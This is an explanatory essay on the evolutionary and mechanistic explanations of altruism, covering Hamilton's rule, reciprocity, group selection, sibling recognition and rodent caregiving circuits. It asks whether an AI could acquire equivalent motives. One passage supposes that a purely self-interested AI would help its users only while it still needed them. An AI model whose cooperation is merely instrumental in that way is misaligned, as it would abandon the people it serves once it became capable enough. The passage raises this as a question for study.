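# Proximate and ultimate explanations of altruism, and what an AI analogue would need

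## What is the difference between a proximate and an ultimate explanation?

A small child steps off the kerb in front of a car, and a parent runs into the road and pulls the child back. Biologists can explain this act in two ways. A proximate explanation describes what happened in the parent: the sight of the child in danger caused alarm, a bond built over years made this child's safety matter more than almost anything else, and the parent moved before there was time to weigh the risk. An ultimate explanation describes why human parents react like that at all. In the distant past, parents who protected their children had more children who survived to adulthood. Those children inherited whatever had made their parents protective, so the trait spread.

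An account of the alarm and the bond is a *proximate explanation*, which describes how a trait works and develops in an individual. An account of the ancestors is an *ultimate explanation*, which describes why the trait exists, in terms of the selection that favoured it and the fitness (roughly, reproductive success) it brought.

### Mayr's warbler

The Harvard zoologist Ernst Mayr popularized the two terms. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), he asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. He gave four answers, which he considered equally legitimate. First, the bird eats insects and would have starved if it had stayed for the winter. Second, its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain environmental signals, whereas the screech owl nesting next to it had no such constitution and stayed. Third,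 the days had become short enough for the bird to be ready to migrate. Fourth, a northerly wind had brought a mass of cold air through the area that day.

Mayr called the short days and cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the migration. He called the lack of winter food and the bird's genetic constitution the ultimate causes, which natural selection had built into the system over thousands of generations. He insisted that a complete understanding needs both. The warbler can respond to short days and a cold wind without any idea of winter, just as the parent in the road can act without thinking of descendants.

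Mayr's terms have caused confusion ever since. He said that biologists ask "How?" when they study proximate causes and "Why?" when they study ultimate causes, and he called the study of how-questions "functional biology". But a trait's adaptive function is part of its ultimate explanation, as Nesse (2018) points out in *Tinbergen's four questions*. Nesse adds that Mayr himself recommended replacing "ultimate" with "evolutionary" because of the word's associations. "Ultimate" has remained in use, but an ultimate explanation is no deeper or truer than a proximate one, and it does not reveal anyone's real motive.

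Mayr was firm that natural selection has no purpose. A migrating bird acts purposefully, he wrote, in the sense that a programmed computer does, because it carries a program that directs its behaviour towards an end. So when someone says that the parent's dash into the road was "for" passing on genes, the remark is shorthand for evolutionary history. The parent was trying to get the child out of the way of the car, and neither the parent nor natural selection was aiming to spread genes.

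### Tinbergen's four questions

Two years after Mayr's paper the ethologist Niko Tinbergen (ethology is the biological study of behaviour) divided the matter more finely. In *On aims and methods of ethology* he took over three problems that he credited to Julian Huxley, namely causation, survival value and evolution, and added a fourth, ontogeny, which is the development of the individual. Nesse sorts the four into two proximate questions and two evolutionary ones. Applied to the parent in the road, they come out roughly like this:

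| Question | Kind | What it asks | An answer for the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism (Tinbergen's "causation") | Proximate | What produces the behaviour when it happens? | Alarm at the child's danger, and a bond with that child |
| Development ("ontogeny") | Proximate | How does the trait come about in one individual's life? | The bond grew through years of care, and the parent had learned what cars do |
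| Survival value | Ultimate | How has the trait affected fitness? | Protected children more often lived to have children of their own |
| Evolutionary history | Ultimate | What earlier forms did the trait come from? | The care that animals gave to helpless young long before there were people |

The second row often confuses readers new to the scheme. Learning is proximate, like hormones and nerves, because it is part of how a trait develops in one individual. Mayr gives two examples. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species, such as a song sparrow, and seeks out other young cowbirds as soon as it can leave its foster parents, though it has never seen one. A newly hatched goose accepts as its parent the first moving thing it can follow. The cowbird inherits something like a definite picture of its own kind, while the gosling inherits only a capacity to form a picture from experience.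 "It learned to" is a valid proximate explanation of why the gosling follows a particular goose. The explanation of why goslings learn in that way, at that age and from that sort of object is partly ultimate.

Tinbergen thought an ultimate explanation could be more than a plausible story about the past, because claims about survival value can be tested. Taborsky (2014), in *Tribute to Tinbergen*, thinks the 1963 paper's most important contribution was to argue that survival value is as open to experiment as mechanism is, at a time when ethologists mostly neglected it. Tinbergen's own example was his work on gulls, which remove the empty eggshells from their nests after the chicks hatch. He and his colleagues had run experiments on whether this helps to camouflage the brood. But he acknowledged that experimenters often have to work in conditions unlike the animal's natural ones, and wrote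 that the final test of survival value is survival in the natural environment. Ultimate explanations of human altruism rest on less direct evidence than such tests, because nobody can rerun the ancestral past.

Tinbergen described his fourfold scheme as "pragmatic rather than logical", and biologists still argue over how cleanly its parts can be separated. But it works well enough for identifying which question somebody is answering.

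### Two meanings of altruism

The word "altruism" has two meanings, one about consequences and the other about motives.

*Biological altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007) places it in a grid that goes back to the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Mutual benefit helps both parties, selfishness helps the actor and harms the other, spite harms both, and altruism harms the actor and helps the other. The paper measures benefit and harm in offspring over a whole life, so later effects of an act count too. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry neighbour loses food that night, but if the neighbour returns the favour on a night when the donor would have starved, the donor gains overall and the gift was not altruistic by this definition.

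*Psychological altruism* is a desire for another's welfare for its own sake, whatever its effect on reproduction. Someone who visits a sick uncle in the hope of an inheritance wants the uncle to be comfortable, but only as a means to the money. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a desire is for its own sake if it does not depend on a belief that satisfying it will bring about something else the person wants. Philosophers call this an "ultimate desire". The term is confusing here because biologists would call a parent's ultimate desire that the child should live a proximate cause of the rescue.

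Each kind of altruism can occur without the other. A sterile worker ant spends her life feeding larvae and defending the nest. She leaves no offspring, so her personal fitness is zero, but her work greatly helps the queen reproduce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* calls this behaviour maximally altruistic, though the ant presumably has no conscious intentions.

An act can also be psychologically altruistic without being biologically altruistic. Suppose a woman who has raised her own children and is past the age of having more adopts a stranger's child because she wants that child to have a good life. Her motive is altruistic, but the adoption doesn't reduce her number of offspring, so it isn't biologically altruistic unless it damages her own children's prospects. A couple who adopt instead of having children do lower their reproductive success, and the Stanford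 Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts that kind of adoption as biologically altruistic. If they also want the child's good for its own sake, the adoption is altruistic in both senses.

The parent in the road is an even simpler case than adoption. Most people would readily call the rescue altruistic, and they would be right if the parent wanted the child to live for the child's own sake. But by the definitions that West and colleagues use, saving one's offspring directly benefits one's own fitness, so protecting one's children is not, as a rule, biological altruism. Whether an act is altruistic in one sense therefore doesn't determine whether it is altruistic in the other.

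### Why the explanations do not compete

Proximate and ultimate explanations answer different questions, so the truth of one is no evidence against the other. For example, an older sister who runs out to rescue her brother may act from love, and such behaviour may also have spread through *kin selection*, which is selection for helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Kin selection would then be the ultimate explanation of her love, which is itself the proximate explanation of the rescue.

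People often break this rule. Mayr thought that many heated arguments in biology came from one party talking about proximate causes and the other about ultimate ones, and he gave an example from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that feeding thyroid gland to a tadpole makes its legs grow at once, even if it is far too young to live on land. Loeb had discovered what triggers leg growth, but this doesn't refute the claim that frogs have legs because legs are useful on land.

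Researchers who study humans still conflate proximate and ultimate explanations. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* identifies the evolution of cooperation as one area where this has happened. Ben‐Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, similarly argue that many theories of human origins look like rivals only because they answer different questions about the same trait.

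Helping may have spread because it produced more copies of the genes behind it, but that doesn't make the helper's motives selfish. The usual mistake about altruism is to conclude that kindness must be a front for self-interest, as the biologist Michael Ghiselin suggested in 1974: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed". Genes have interests only in metaphor, and the genetic benefit can explain why a trait spread without being among the helper's motives. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes an argument against the cynical view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If taking good care of children raises fitness, parents who really care about their children will probably leave more descendants than parents who only pretend to, and selection will have favoured real care. The argument shows that an evolutionary origin is no reason to doubt that human beings are psychological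 altruists, though it doesn't prove that they are.

Two explanations of the same kind can still conflict. If one psychologist says that people help a victim out of concern for the victim, and another says that they do it to end their own distress at the sight, both are offering proximate explanations, and the two may be incompatible. An ultimate explanation also leaves open much about the proximate mechanism. Selection for helping relatives does not require an animal to know who its relatives are. A bird that feeds whatever chick sits in its nest will usually be feeding its own, and that is enough for selection to favour the behaviour. Cuckoos exploit this by laying their eggs in other birds' nests. When a bird rears a cuckoo's chick, its feeding mechanism is working normally, but in that case it does nothing for the bird's fitness.

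Help for strangers may have a similar structure. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* starts from the usual ultimate explanation, that costly help evolved because it benefits relatives and is often returned, and the usual proximate one, that empathy or sympathy with someone in distress moves people to help. It then suggests that empathy with a distressed victim may have evolved because it made parents look after helpless offspring, and may have come to cover other members of the group during primate evolution. If so, a feeling that selection favoured because it led parents to care for their offspring now also moves people to help strangers.

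### The same distinction and AI

Present AI systems acquire their behaviour differently. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. In *pretraining*, the first stage, software runs the network over a vast amount of human-written text, has it predict each next word or fragment of a word, and measures the error. The software then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. This is *gradient descent*, and after a great many repetitions the network can continue most texts much as a person would. Pretraining is thus a form of *imitative learning*, learning to produce what a human would produce in the same situation, with no separate goal. Developers then train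 the network further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which the network tries out answers or actions, a *reward function* scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from another model that stands in for them, or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. The reward function provides the signal that determines which outcomes count as good for a learning system, and innate drives such as hunger and pain play a similar part in animals.

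To care about people, would an AI have to repeat the natural selection that produced human altruism, or would it need only the proximate mechanisms? Could it acquire equivalent mechanisms through general learning, by design or by imitating people? If it did, would the caring last?

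## Why did natural selection favour altruism?

Suppose some vervet monkeys in a group give an alarm call when they see a predator, and others keep quiet. A caller draws attention to itself, while the quiet monkeys hear the warnings without taking that risk. Other things being equal, the quiet ones should leave more offspring and calling should die out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show why altruism puzzled biologists from Darwin onwards. Their proposed solutions all depend on who benefits from the help.

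### Hamilton's rule

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from parental care, which nobody found puzzling. A gene that makes parents look after their young can spread because each of the young has a one-in-two chance of carrying it. A full sibling has the same chance, so a gene that makes animals help their full siblings could spread in the same way.

Hamilton's rule gives the condition for this, using three quantities:

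- *c*, the cost, is the number of offspring that the helper forgoes by helping.
- *b*, the benefit, is the number of extra offspring that the recipient has because of the help.
- *r*, the relatedness, is the chance that the recipient carries a copy of a given gene of the helper's because both inherited it from the same ancestor.

Take a rare gene that makes its carriers help. Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one of the two at random to each offspring. A helper with one copy of the helping gene therefore passes it to half its offspring. By helping, it loses *c* offspring and so, on average, *c*/2 copies of the gene. The recipient has *b* extra offspring. With probability *r* the recipient carries the gene too, and in that case half of the extra offspring inherit it, which adds *rb*/2 copies on average. Helping adds more copies than it removes when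 *rb*/2 is greater than *c*/2, or more simply when

*rb* > *c*.

For full siblings, *r* is 1/2, because the helper got the gene from one parent, and that parent had a one-in-two chance of passing the same copy to the sibling. For first cousins, *r* is 1/8, the product of three one-in-two chances: that the helper got the gene from the parent through whom the cousins are related, that this parent's sibling also carries it, and that the sibling passed it on to the cousin.

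Suppose an act of help costs the helper one offspring and gives the recipient three. If the recipient is a full sibling, *rb* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours helping. Over a hundred such acts, the helpers forgo 100 offspring, 50 of whom would have carried the gene, and their siblings have 300 more, 75 of whom carry it. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* is only 1/8 × 3 = 3/8, and a hundred acts replace the 50 lost carriers with about 19. For selection to favour helping a cousin, the benefit would have to be more than eight times the cost. Hamilton wrote that in a world where genes strictly determined behaviour, nobody would die to save one other person, but everyone would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

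A gene spreads only if it becomes more common relative to its alternatives. This answers the common objection that selection ought to favour kindness to everyone because all members of a species have nearly all their genes in common. Help given at random reaches carriers and non-carriers in proportion to their numbers, so it doesn't increase the gene's share of the population, and the helpers themselves reproduce less. Relatedness matters because it makes a recipient *more* likely than the average animal to carry the gene.

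West and colleagues distinguish two ways help can reach relatives: kin discrimination, where animals direct help to relatives, and limited dispersal, where animals stay so close to their birthplace that even indiscriminate help to neighbours mostly reaches kin. Altruism can also evolve without kinship if another process brings carriers of the gene for altruism together, though in practice kinship is by far the most common such process.

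### Squirrels that adopt

Testing the rule in the wild means measuring how many surviving young the helper loses and the recipient gains. This is hard in social animals, because a female that adopts an orphan may also gain from living in a bigger group. Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010), in *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, avoided the problem by studying squirrels in the Yukon that live alone and defend their territories all year. Over 19 years they followed 2,230 litters, built a family tree through the mothers, and found five cases in which a nursing female raised another female's young.

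In all five adoptions, the adopter was related to the orphan by at least 1/8, although each orphan had two to four nursing females living nearby and only one of them was kin. If adopters were chosen at random from these neighbours, the chance that all five would be relatives was 1%. The team also found 29 orphaned litters that no female adopted, although at least one nursing female lived nearby. In 27 of these cases, none of the nursing neighbours was kin.

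In the other two cases, a relative was available but did not adopt, so the rule itself has to distinguish these cases from the adoptions. An extra mouth lowers the chance that a female's own young will survive until spring, and the more young she has, the more she stands to lose. Gorrell and colleagues took this loss, weighted by her relatedness of 1/2 to her own young, as *c*, and the orphan's chance of surviving in its new litter as *b*. Their results imply that each additional squirrel lowers every littermate's chance of survival by about 3.5 percentage points. A female with two young of her own therefore loses 2 × 1/2 × 0.035, or 0.035. The orphan's chance of survival with her is about 0.28, and an eighth of that is also about 0.035, so she gains very slightly. For a female with three young, the loss rises to 0.053 and the weighted benefit falls to 0.031, so she loses overall.

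Two of the five adopters had two young of their own, while both of the relatives that failed to adopt had three. Another two adopters had just lost their litters, so they had no young to put at risk. The fifth had four, but genetic tests showed that her relatedness to the orphan was about 0.37, which was high enough for selection to favour adoption.

The rule sorted all seven cases correctly, but some only narrowly. In two adoptions the estimated gain was 0.0002, so a tiny error in the survival estimates would turn it into a loss. By the paper's estimates, the two females without litters would also have gained more from adopting two orphans than one, but each took only one, though more were probably available. The evidence that squirrels adopt only kin is stronger than the evidence that they adopt exactly when the gain is positive.

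In a second field study, the benefit of helping exceeded the loss to the helper by a larger margin. Some long-tailed tits help at the nests of others, and *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* puts the average relatedness between helper and brood at 0.16. A helper adds about 0.29 surviving males to the next generation of breeders, which is worth about 0.047 after weighting by relatedness. Helping also makes the helper less likely to survive the year, a loss of 0.029 in the same units.

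*Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* argues that such studies don't amount to a test of the rule, because they usually start from a behaviour that animals already show, and that selection has therefore presumably favoured, and then check that the estimated *rb* exceeds *c*. Allen (2025) explains another problem in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*: the simple rule assumes that the benefit and the cost can each be captured by a single number, but real effects often don't simply add together. For example, a fourth helper at a nest may achieve much less than the first.

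The standard fix is to redefine *b* and *c* as the slopes of a straight line fitted to data from one generation. The rule then holds whenever the trait has become more common, but Allen points out that it no longer predicts anything, because the biologist has to know the change in advance. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) replaces the straight line with whatever curve fits the case, and adds a term to the rule for each bend in the curve. The simple version is still often a good guide. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* found that it predicted when altruism would evolve among robots, even though their genetics broke several of its assumptions. The more complicated versions keep Hamilton's central idea, that help which lowers the helper's own fitness can spread if it reaches other carriers of the gene more often than it would by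 chance.

### Help that comes back

Kin selection cannot explain help between unrelated animals or between different species. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed an explanation in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). An animal that gives something up to help another may gain more than it lost if the recipient helps it later. Such help, like the vampire bat's gift of blood, isn't biological altruism in the strict sense, but biologists still use Trivers's name for it.

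One of his examples comes from coral reefs, where small cleaner fish eat the parasites in the mouths of large fish. When a predator attacks, a large fish will sometimes wait for the cleaner to get out before fleeing, though it could escape sooner by swallowing the cleaner. Because it visits the same cleaner many times, keeping the cleaner alive may be worth the brief danger.

Such arrangements are vulnerable to cheating. Imagine two animals that can each give up an amount *c* to provide the other with a larger benefit *b*. If both help, each gains *b* − *c*, and if neither helps, both get nothing. If only one helps, it loses *c* and the other gains *b*. When the two meet only once, each does better by refusing to help, whatever the other does. Biologists use the term "defector" for an animal that refuses.

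Natural selection can favour helping when the same individuals meet repeatedly. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) describes a tournament in which computer programs played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Tit-for-tat, which helps at the first meeting and then copies its partner's previous move, earned the highest payoff.

Let *w* be the chance that two animals will meet again after any given meeting. The expected number of meetings is then 1 + *w* + *w*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *w*). Two animals that play tit-for-tat help each other every time, so each can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). Suppose that a constant defector appears among them. It gains *b* from its partner at the first meeting and nothing after that, because the partner stops helping. Tit-for-tat does at least as well as the defector if

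(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives *b* − *c* ≥ *b* − *wb*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, tit-for-tat resists defection only if the chance of meeting again is at least one in three. If the chance is one in two, a tit-for-tat player can expect 2/(1/2) = 4, against the defector's 3, so defection cannot spread. If it is one in four, the tit-for-tat player can expect 2/(3/4), or about 2.7, and the defector does better.

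This shows that reciprocity can persist once it is common, but it doesn't explain how reciprocity gets started. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses *c* the first time it meets each of them and gets nothing back. With the same costs and benefits and a one-in-two chance of meeting again, tit-for-tat earns 4 with each partner of its own kind and loses 1 with each defector, so it comes out ahead if more than a fifth of its partners also play tit-for-tat. Relatives are likely to have the same strategy, so a family living close together could provide enough of these partners.

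Animals sometimes behave as the theory predicts. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment in which 32 pairs of flycatchers could help drive an owl away from a pair that had earlier helped them, or from a pair that had not. Thirty helped the pair that had helped them, two stayed at their nest, and none helped the other pair. Vampire bats are also more likely to give blood to bats that have recently given blood to them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there are rather few clear cases in other species, probably because few animals both meet often enough and recognize each other individually.

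Partners can also enforce cooperation by punishing cheats or refusing to help animals with a bad reputation. Some researchers add "strong reciprocity", a readiness to reward and punish others even when doing so leaves one worse off overall.

### Selection between groups

Darwin explained altruism by its benefit to the group. He admitted that a man who was ready to die for his comrades would often leave no children, but argued that a tribe with many such men would defeat other tribes. By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists assumed that animals behave for the good of the group or the species. George Williams and John Maynard Smith attacked this assumption in the 1960s. Even if a group of altruists does better than other groups, a selfish member gets the benefits without making the sacrifices, has more offspring than the rest, and leaves selfish descendants who eventually take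 over. Individuals also reproduce much faster than groups do, so the takeover will usually happen before the group has had time to benefit from its altruism.

Since the 1990s some biologists have revived group selection in a more careful form that resembles kin selection. Suppose that animals interact in pairs, with numbers of offspring taken from an illustration in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Two altruists have 11 offspring each, and two selfish animals have 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish animal has 20 and the altruist has none. If each pair counts as a very small group, altruist pairs have 22 offspring in total, mixed pairs 20 and selfish pairs 10. Groups with more altruists therefore have more offspring, although the altruist in a mixed group has fewer than its partner.

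Whether altruism spreads depends on who is paired with whom. If half the population is altruistic and pairs form at random, altruists average 5.5 offspring and selfish animals 12.5, so altruism disappears. If animals always pair with their own type, altruists average 11 and selfish animals 5, so altruism spreads. Altruists average more offspring than selfish animals once more than about 77% of pairs are of the same type.

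Group selectionists would say that altruism spreads here because selection between groups outweighs selection within them, while kin selectionists would say that it spreads because altruists mostly help other altruists. Both are describing the same arithmetic, and the two approaches are mathematically equivalent in most cases, perhaps all, as Hamilton had recognized by 1975. Biologists still argue, sometimes bitterly, about which description is more illuminating and whether the revived theory of group selection is the one that Williams and Maynard Smith attacked.

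### What the theories leave open

This mathematics doesn't describe what goes on in the helper. In two passages, Hamilton described how behaviour will look from outside. He wrote that organisms should evolve so that each "appears to be attempting" to maximize its inclusive fitness, which is its own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. In the other passage, quoted in The Conversation's *Origins of altruism*, he wrote that the individual "will seem to value" a neighbour's fitness according to their relatedness.

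Nobody yet knows how a squirrel decides whether to adopt an orphan, though she presumably doesn't multiply survival chances by degrees of kinship. When researchers swapped young between nests, the foster young grew as fast as the female's own, so she doesn't seem to tell them apart once they are in her nest. Gorrell and colleagues guess that she recognizes the orphan's mother while the mother is still alive. Squirrels identify their neighbours partly by their territorial calls, but Shonfield and colleagues (2017) found that they responded no differently to the unprompted calls of kin and non-kin.

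Reciprocity also doesn't require a particular motive. The programs that reciprocated in Axelrod and Hamilton's tournament felt nothing. A person might follow the same pattern out of gratitude and resentment, or by calculating future favours, and the payoffs would be identical.

What the theories do specify is the circumstances in which helping can spread:

- Kin selection needs recipients who carry the same genes as the helper more often than chance would allow, and a benefit large enough to satisfy *rb* > *c*.
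- Reciprocity needs partners who meet repeatedly, with *w* at least *c*/*b*, and who can tell a cheat from a helper. Each must also have the power to withhold something the other needs. If the partner had to go on helping regardless, a defector would gain *b* at every meeting and a helper only *b* − *c*, however often they met.
- Group selection needs groups that differ in their share of altruists, and an advantage for the more altruistic groups that outweighs the gains of the selfish members within them.

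The conditions for kin selection and group selection apply to the population in which a trait spread, but they don't give an individual a reason to help if it doesn't care how many copies of its genes there are. The condition for reciprocity can also give an individual a reason to help now. An entirely selfish agent that can foresee the consequences will help a partner as long as *w* is at least *c*/*b*, and will stop when the partner can no longer withhold anything the agent needs. An AI system shares no genes with its users, and how long it would keep needing their help depends on how capable it becomes.

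## What makes an animal or a person help?

Hamilton's rule depends on relatedness, but animals cannot see each other's genes. They have to rely on cues, which can mislead them, as when a cuckoo fools another bird into raising its chick. People rely on cues too, so someone who does more for a brother than for a neighbour must be responding to something they can perceive or remember.

### How people recognize siblings

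Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that children use two cues to identify their siblings. An older child can see its mother care for a newborn, and in ancestral conditions a baby in her constant care was very probably a sibling. A younger child was not yet alive when its mother nursed the older one, so it has to rely on a weaker cue, the number of years the two have lived together while growing up.

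The researchers asked 154 young people how many favours they had done for a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Together, the answers gave an altruism score from 0 to 16 for each of 287 siblings. The researchers counted people as having seen their mother care for a sibling if they had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they shared a mother.

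Among people who had not seen their mother with the sibling as a baby, altruism toward that sibling rose with the years spent together, with a correlation of 0.41 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Among people who had seen this, the correlation was close to zero, because they were altruistic even if they had spent little time together. It took roughly 14 to 18 years in the same home to match the effect of having seen one's mother with the baby. Both cues also predicted moral opposition to incest between siblings, and years together predicted disgust at the idea of sex with that sibling. An unconscious estimate of kinship would produce this combination, while general fondness would be unlikely to. Years with a sibling did not predict how generous people thought they were in general.

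Step-siblings and adopted siblings provide the sharpest test because people know they are unrelated. Here too, the longer people had lived with an older step-sibling or adopted sibling, the more altruistic they were (a correlation of 0.38). But there were only 22 such pairs, and the result was barely significant.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that years together matter more than beliefs about relatedness. Their supplementary figures support this for sexual aversion but not for altruism. Among younger siblings, belief still predicted altruism when the researchers held years together constant (0.29), but years together hardly predicted it when they held belief constant (0.12). Nearly everyone's belief about their siblings is also correct, so the study cannot separate the effect of believing someone is a sibling from the effect of actual relatedness.

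The pattern has held up elsewhere. In *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016) looked for it in six samples from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village in Dominica, asking people whether they would serve part of a sibling's jail sentence. When the first cue was absent, years together predicted altruism in five of the samples, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.63. The result from Argentina was weaker and could have been chance. When the cue was present, years together did not predict altruism in any sample. One Californian sample probably consists largely of the same students as the 2007 sample, since the ages and questions match so closely, but the other samples do not. In the two pairs of samples that the researchers could combine, people were also more altruistic to closer relatives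 after allowing for both cues.

Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, asked 196 people about their childhood relationships with full, half- and step-siblings. Closer relatedness went with better relationships among siblings who had grown up apart. Among those who had shared a home, relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship, though full siblings remembered more conflict than half-siblings did. Hardly any of the siblings who had shared a home were step-siblings, so the comparison there is mostly between full and half-siblings.

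Relatedness can affect feelings only through cues, so if shared upbringing doesn't account for all of its effect, some other cue must account for the rest, such as a family resemblance or being told who one's brother is. Belding's ground squirrels use at least two cues. Sznycer and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers moved newborn squirrels between litters. Squirrels that grew up together showed little aggression towards each other as adults, whether or not they were related. But sisters raised apart were also less aggressive to each other than unrelated females were, probably because they recognized a similar smell.

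### The circuits for looking after young

Recognizing kin is useless to an animal with no inclination to look after them. In mice, much of that inclination depends on the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Some neurons there produce a signalling molecule called galanin. When researchers destroyed these neurons, mice of both sexes became very poor parents, as described in *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*.

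Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that the galanin neurons form largely separate pools, each connected to a different part of the brain. The researchers made the cells sensitive to light, which let them switch one pool on or off while a mouse was near pups.

- Switching on a pool connected to a movement area made mice groom pups more. Virgin male mice usually attack and kill pups, and this pool suppressed the attacks. It did not make mice try harder to reach pups.
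- A second pool connects to the brain's dopamine system, which is involved in motivation and reward. Switching it on made mice climb over a barrier to reach pups more often, but did not change how they treated them. Virgin males climbed over and then attacked.
- A third pool reduced the animals' interest in other adults.

Wanting to be near a pup and treating it gently therefore depend on different cells, and an experimenter can produce one without the other. Steven Byrnes, an AI-safety researcher, has based a model of human social drives on innate brain circuits of this general kind.

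Crude cues can switch on parental care. A male mouse becomes protective of pups about three weeks after mating, when his own might be born, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015). He stays that way until they reach weaning age, about three weeks later, and then becomes dangerous to pups again. During that time he also looks after pups fathered by another male. Mating and living with the pregnant female change his behavior, and he doesn't need to recognize his offspring.

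Oxytocin, a hormone that the body releases during birth and nursing, also carries signals within the brain. *Involvement of MCH-oxytocin neural relay within the hypothalamus in murine nursing behavior* describes the neurons that secrete it as crucial to starting and maintaining maternal behaviour in rodents. Kohl and colleagues found that galanin neurons connect directly to these oxytocin neurons. Oxytocin's role in attachment is less clear. Much of the evidence came from experiments on prairie voles, North American rodents that form lasting pairs, in which drugs that block the oxytocin receptor interfered with bonding. But Berendzen and colleagues reported in 2023 that voles genetically engineered to have no working oxytocin receptor still formed pairs and cared for their young. Apparently, other signals can support these behaviours in an animal that develops without a working receptor.

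The psychologist Stephanie Preston argues in *The origins of altruism in offspring care* (2013) that the human urge to rescue strangers evolved from the mechanisms behind parental care. She draws on the behavior of mother rats, which carry stray pups back to the nest even when the pups aren't their own. In Preston's view, people feel a similar pull when they see someone helpless, distressed and in immediate need, if they know how to help. The theory predicts that people will respond most strongly to victims who resemble helpless infants.

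Experiments on mice, published in *Nature* in 2026, support part of this. According to UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time comforting stressed adults. When the researchers silenced the medial preoptic neurons that had been active during contact with pups, the mice comforted adults less. The paper's abstract, included in Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*, adds that grooming pups also depended on neurons that had been active while the mouse was comforting an adult. The two groups of neurons overlapped only partly. Both kinds of care released dopamine in a part of the brain associated with reward.

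UCLA Health calls this the first direct neural evidence that the drive to help others may have originated in parental care. It is good evidence that helping and parental care share neural mechanisms in present-day mice. Finding out which evolved first would require comparing species.

### Rats, voles and unconscious mice

Affective empathy means feeling something like what another feels because the other feels it. It could move an animal to help another that is not its kin. In the best-known test in rodents, published in 2011, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which they had shut in a narrow transparent tube. Only the free rat could open the door, and nobody trained it to. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open it, compared with 5 of 40 rats in control conditions such as an empty tube or a toy rat. When a second tube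 held five chocolate chips, the rats opened both tubes and left an average of one and a half chips for the cagemate.

The free rat might have wanted company. Bartal's rats kept opening the door when the cagemate was released into a separate space, but by then they had already learned the habit. Silberberg and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats opened the door less readily if doing so didn't bring the two together. But Bartal's group also found that rats on an anti-anxiety drug still opened tubes for chocolate but were much less likely to free a cagemate, which suggests that a rat's own distress partly drives the rescue.

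Results in mice vary. In *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice expressing mutations*, normal females freed a trapped cagemate, but most males took more interest in tubes that were empty or held white chocolate. In an earlier study, up to 70% of younger males from a slightly different strain opened the tube.

Prairie voles comfort each other. Burkett and colleagues (2016) separated pairs of voles and gave one of each pair mild electric shocks out of its partner's sight. When the two met again, the partner groomed the stressed vole more than it groomed one that had only been away. The partner's stress hormones also rose to match, which is close to affective empathy as defined here. Voles comforted mates and familiar companions but not strangers. They stopped when the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that in people is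 active both when they feel pain and when they see someone else in pain.

In 2025 several laboratories described how mice respond to an unconscious companion. Sun, Wu and Hong, in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, observed intense physical contact and grooming around the face and mouth, which helped the unconscious mouse recover sooner. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, attributed the faster recovery to a connection between the tongue and the brain. The helpers sometimes pull out the other mouse's tongue, which looks much like first aid, though Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, asked whether the mice intend to revive anyone and warned against reading human purposes into the behaviour.

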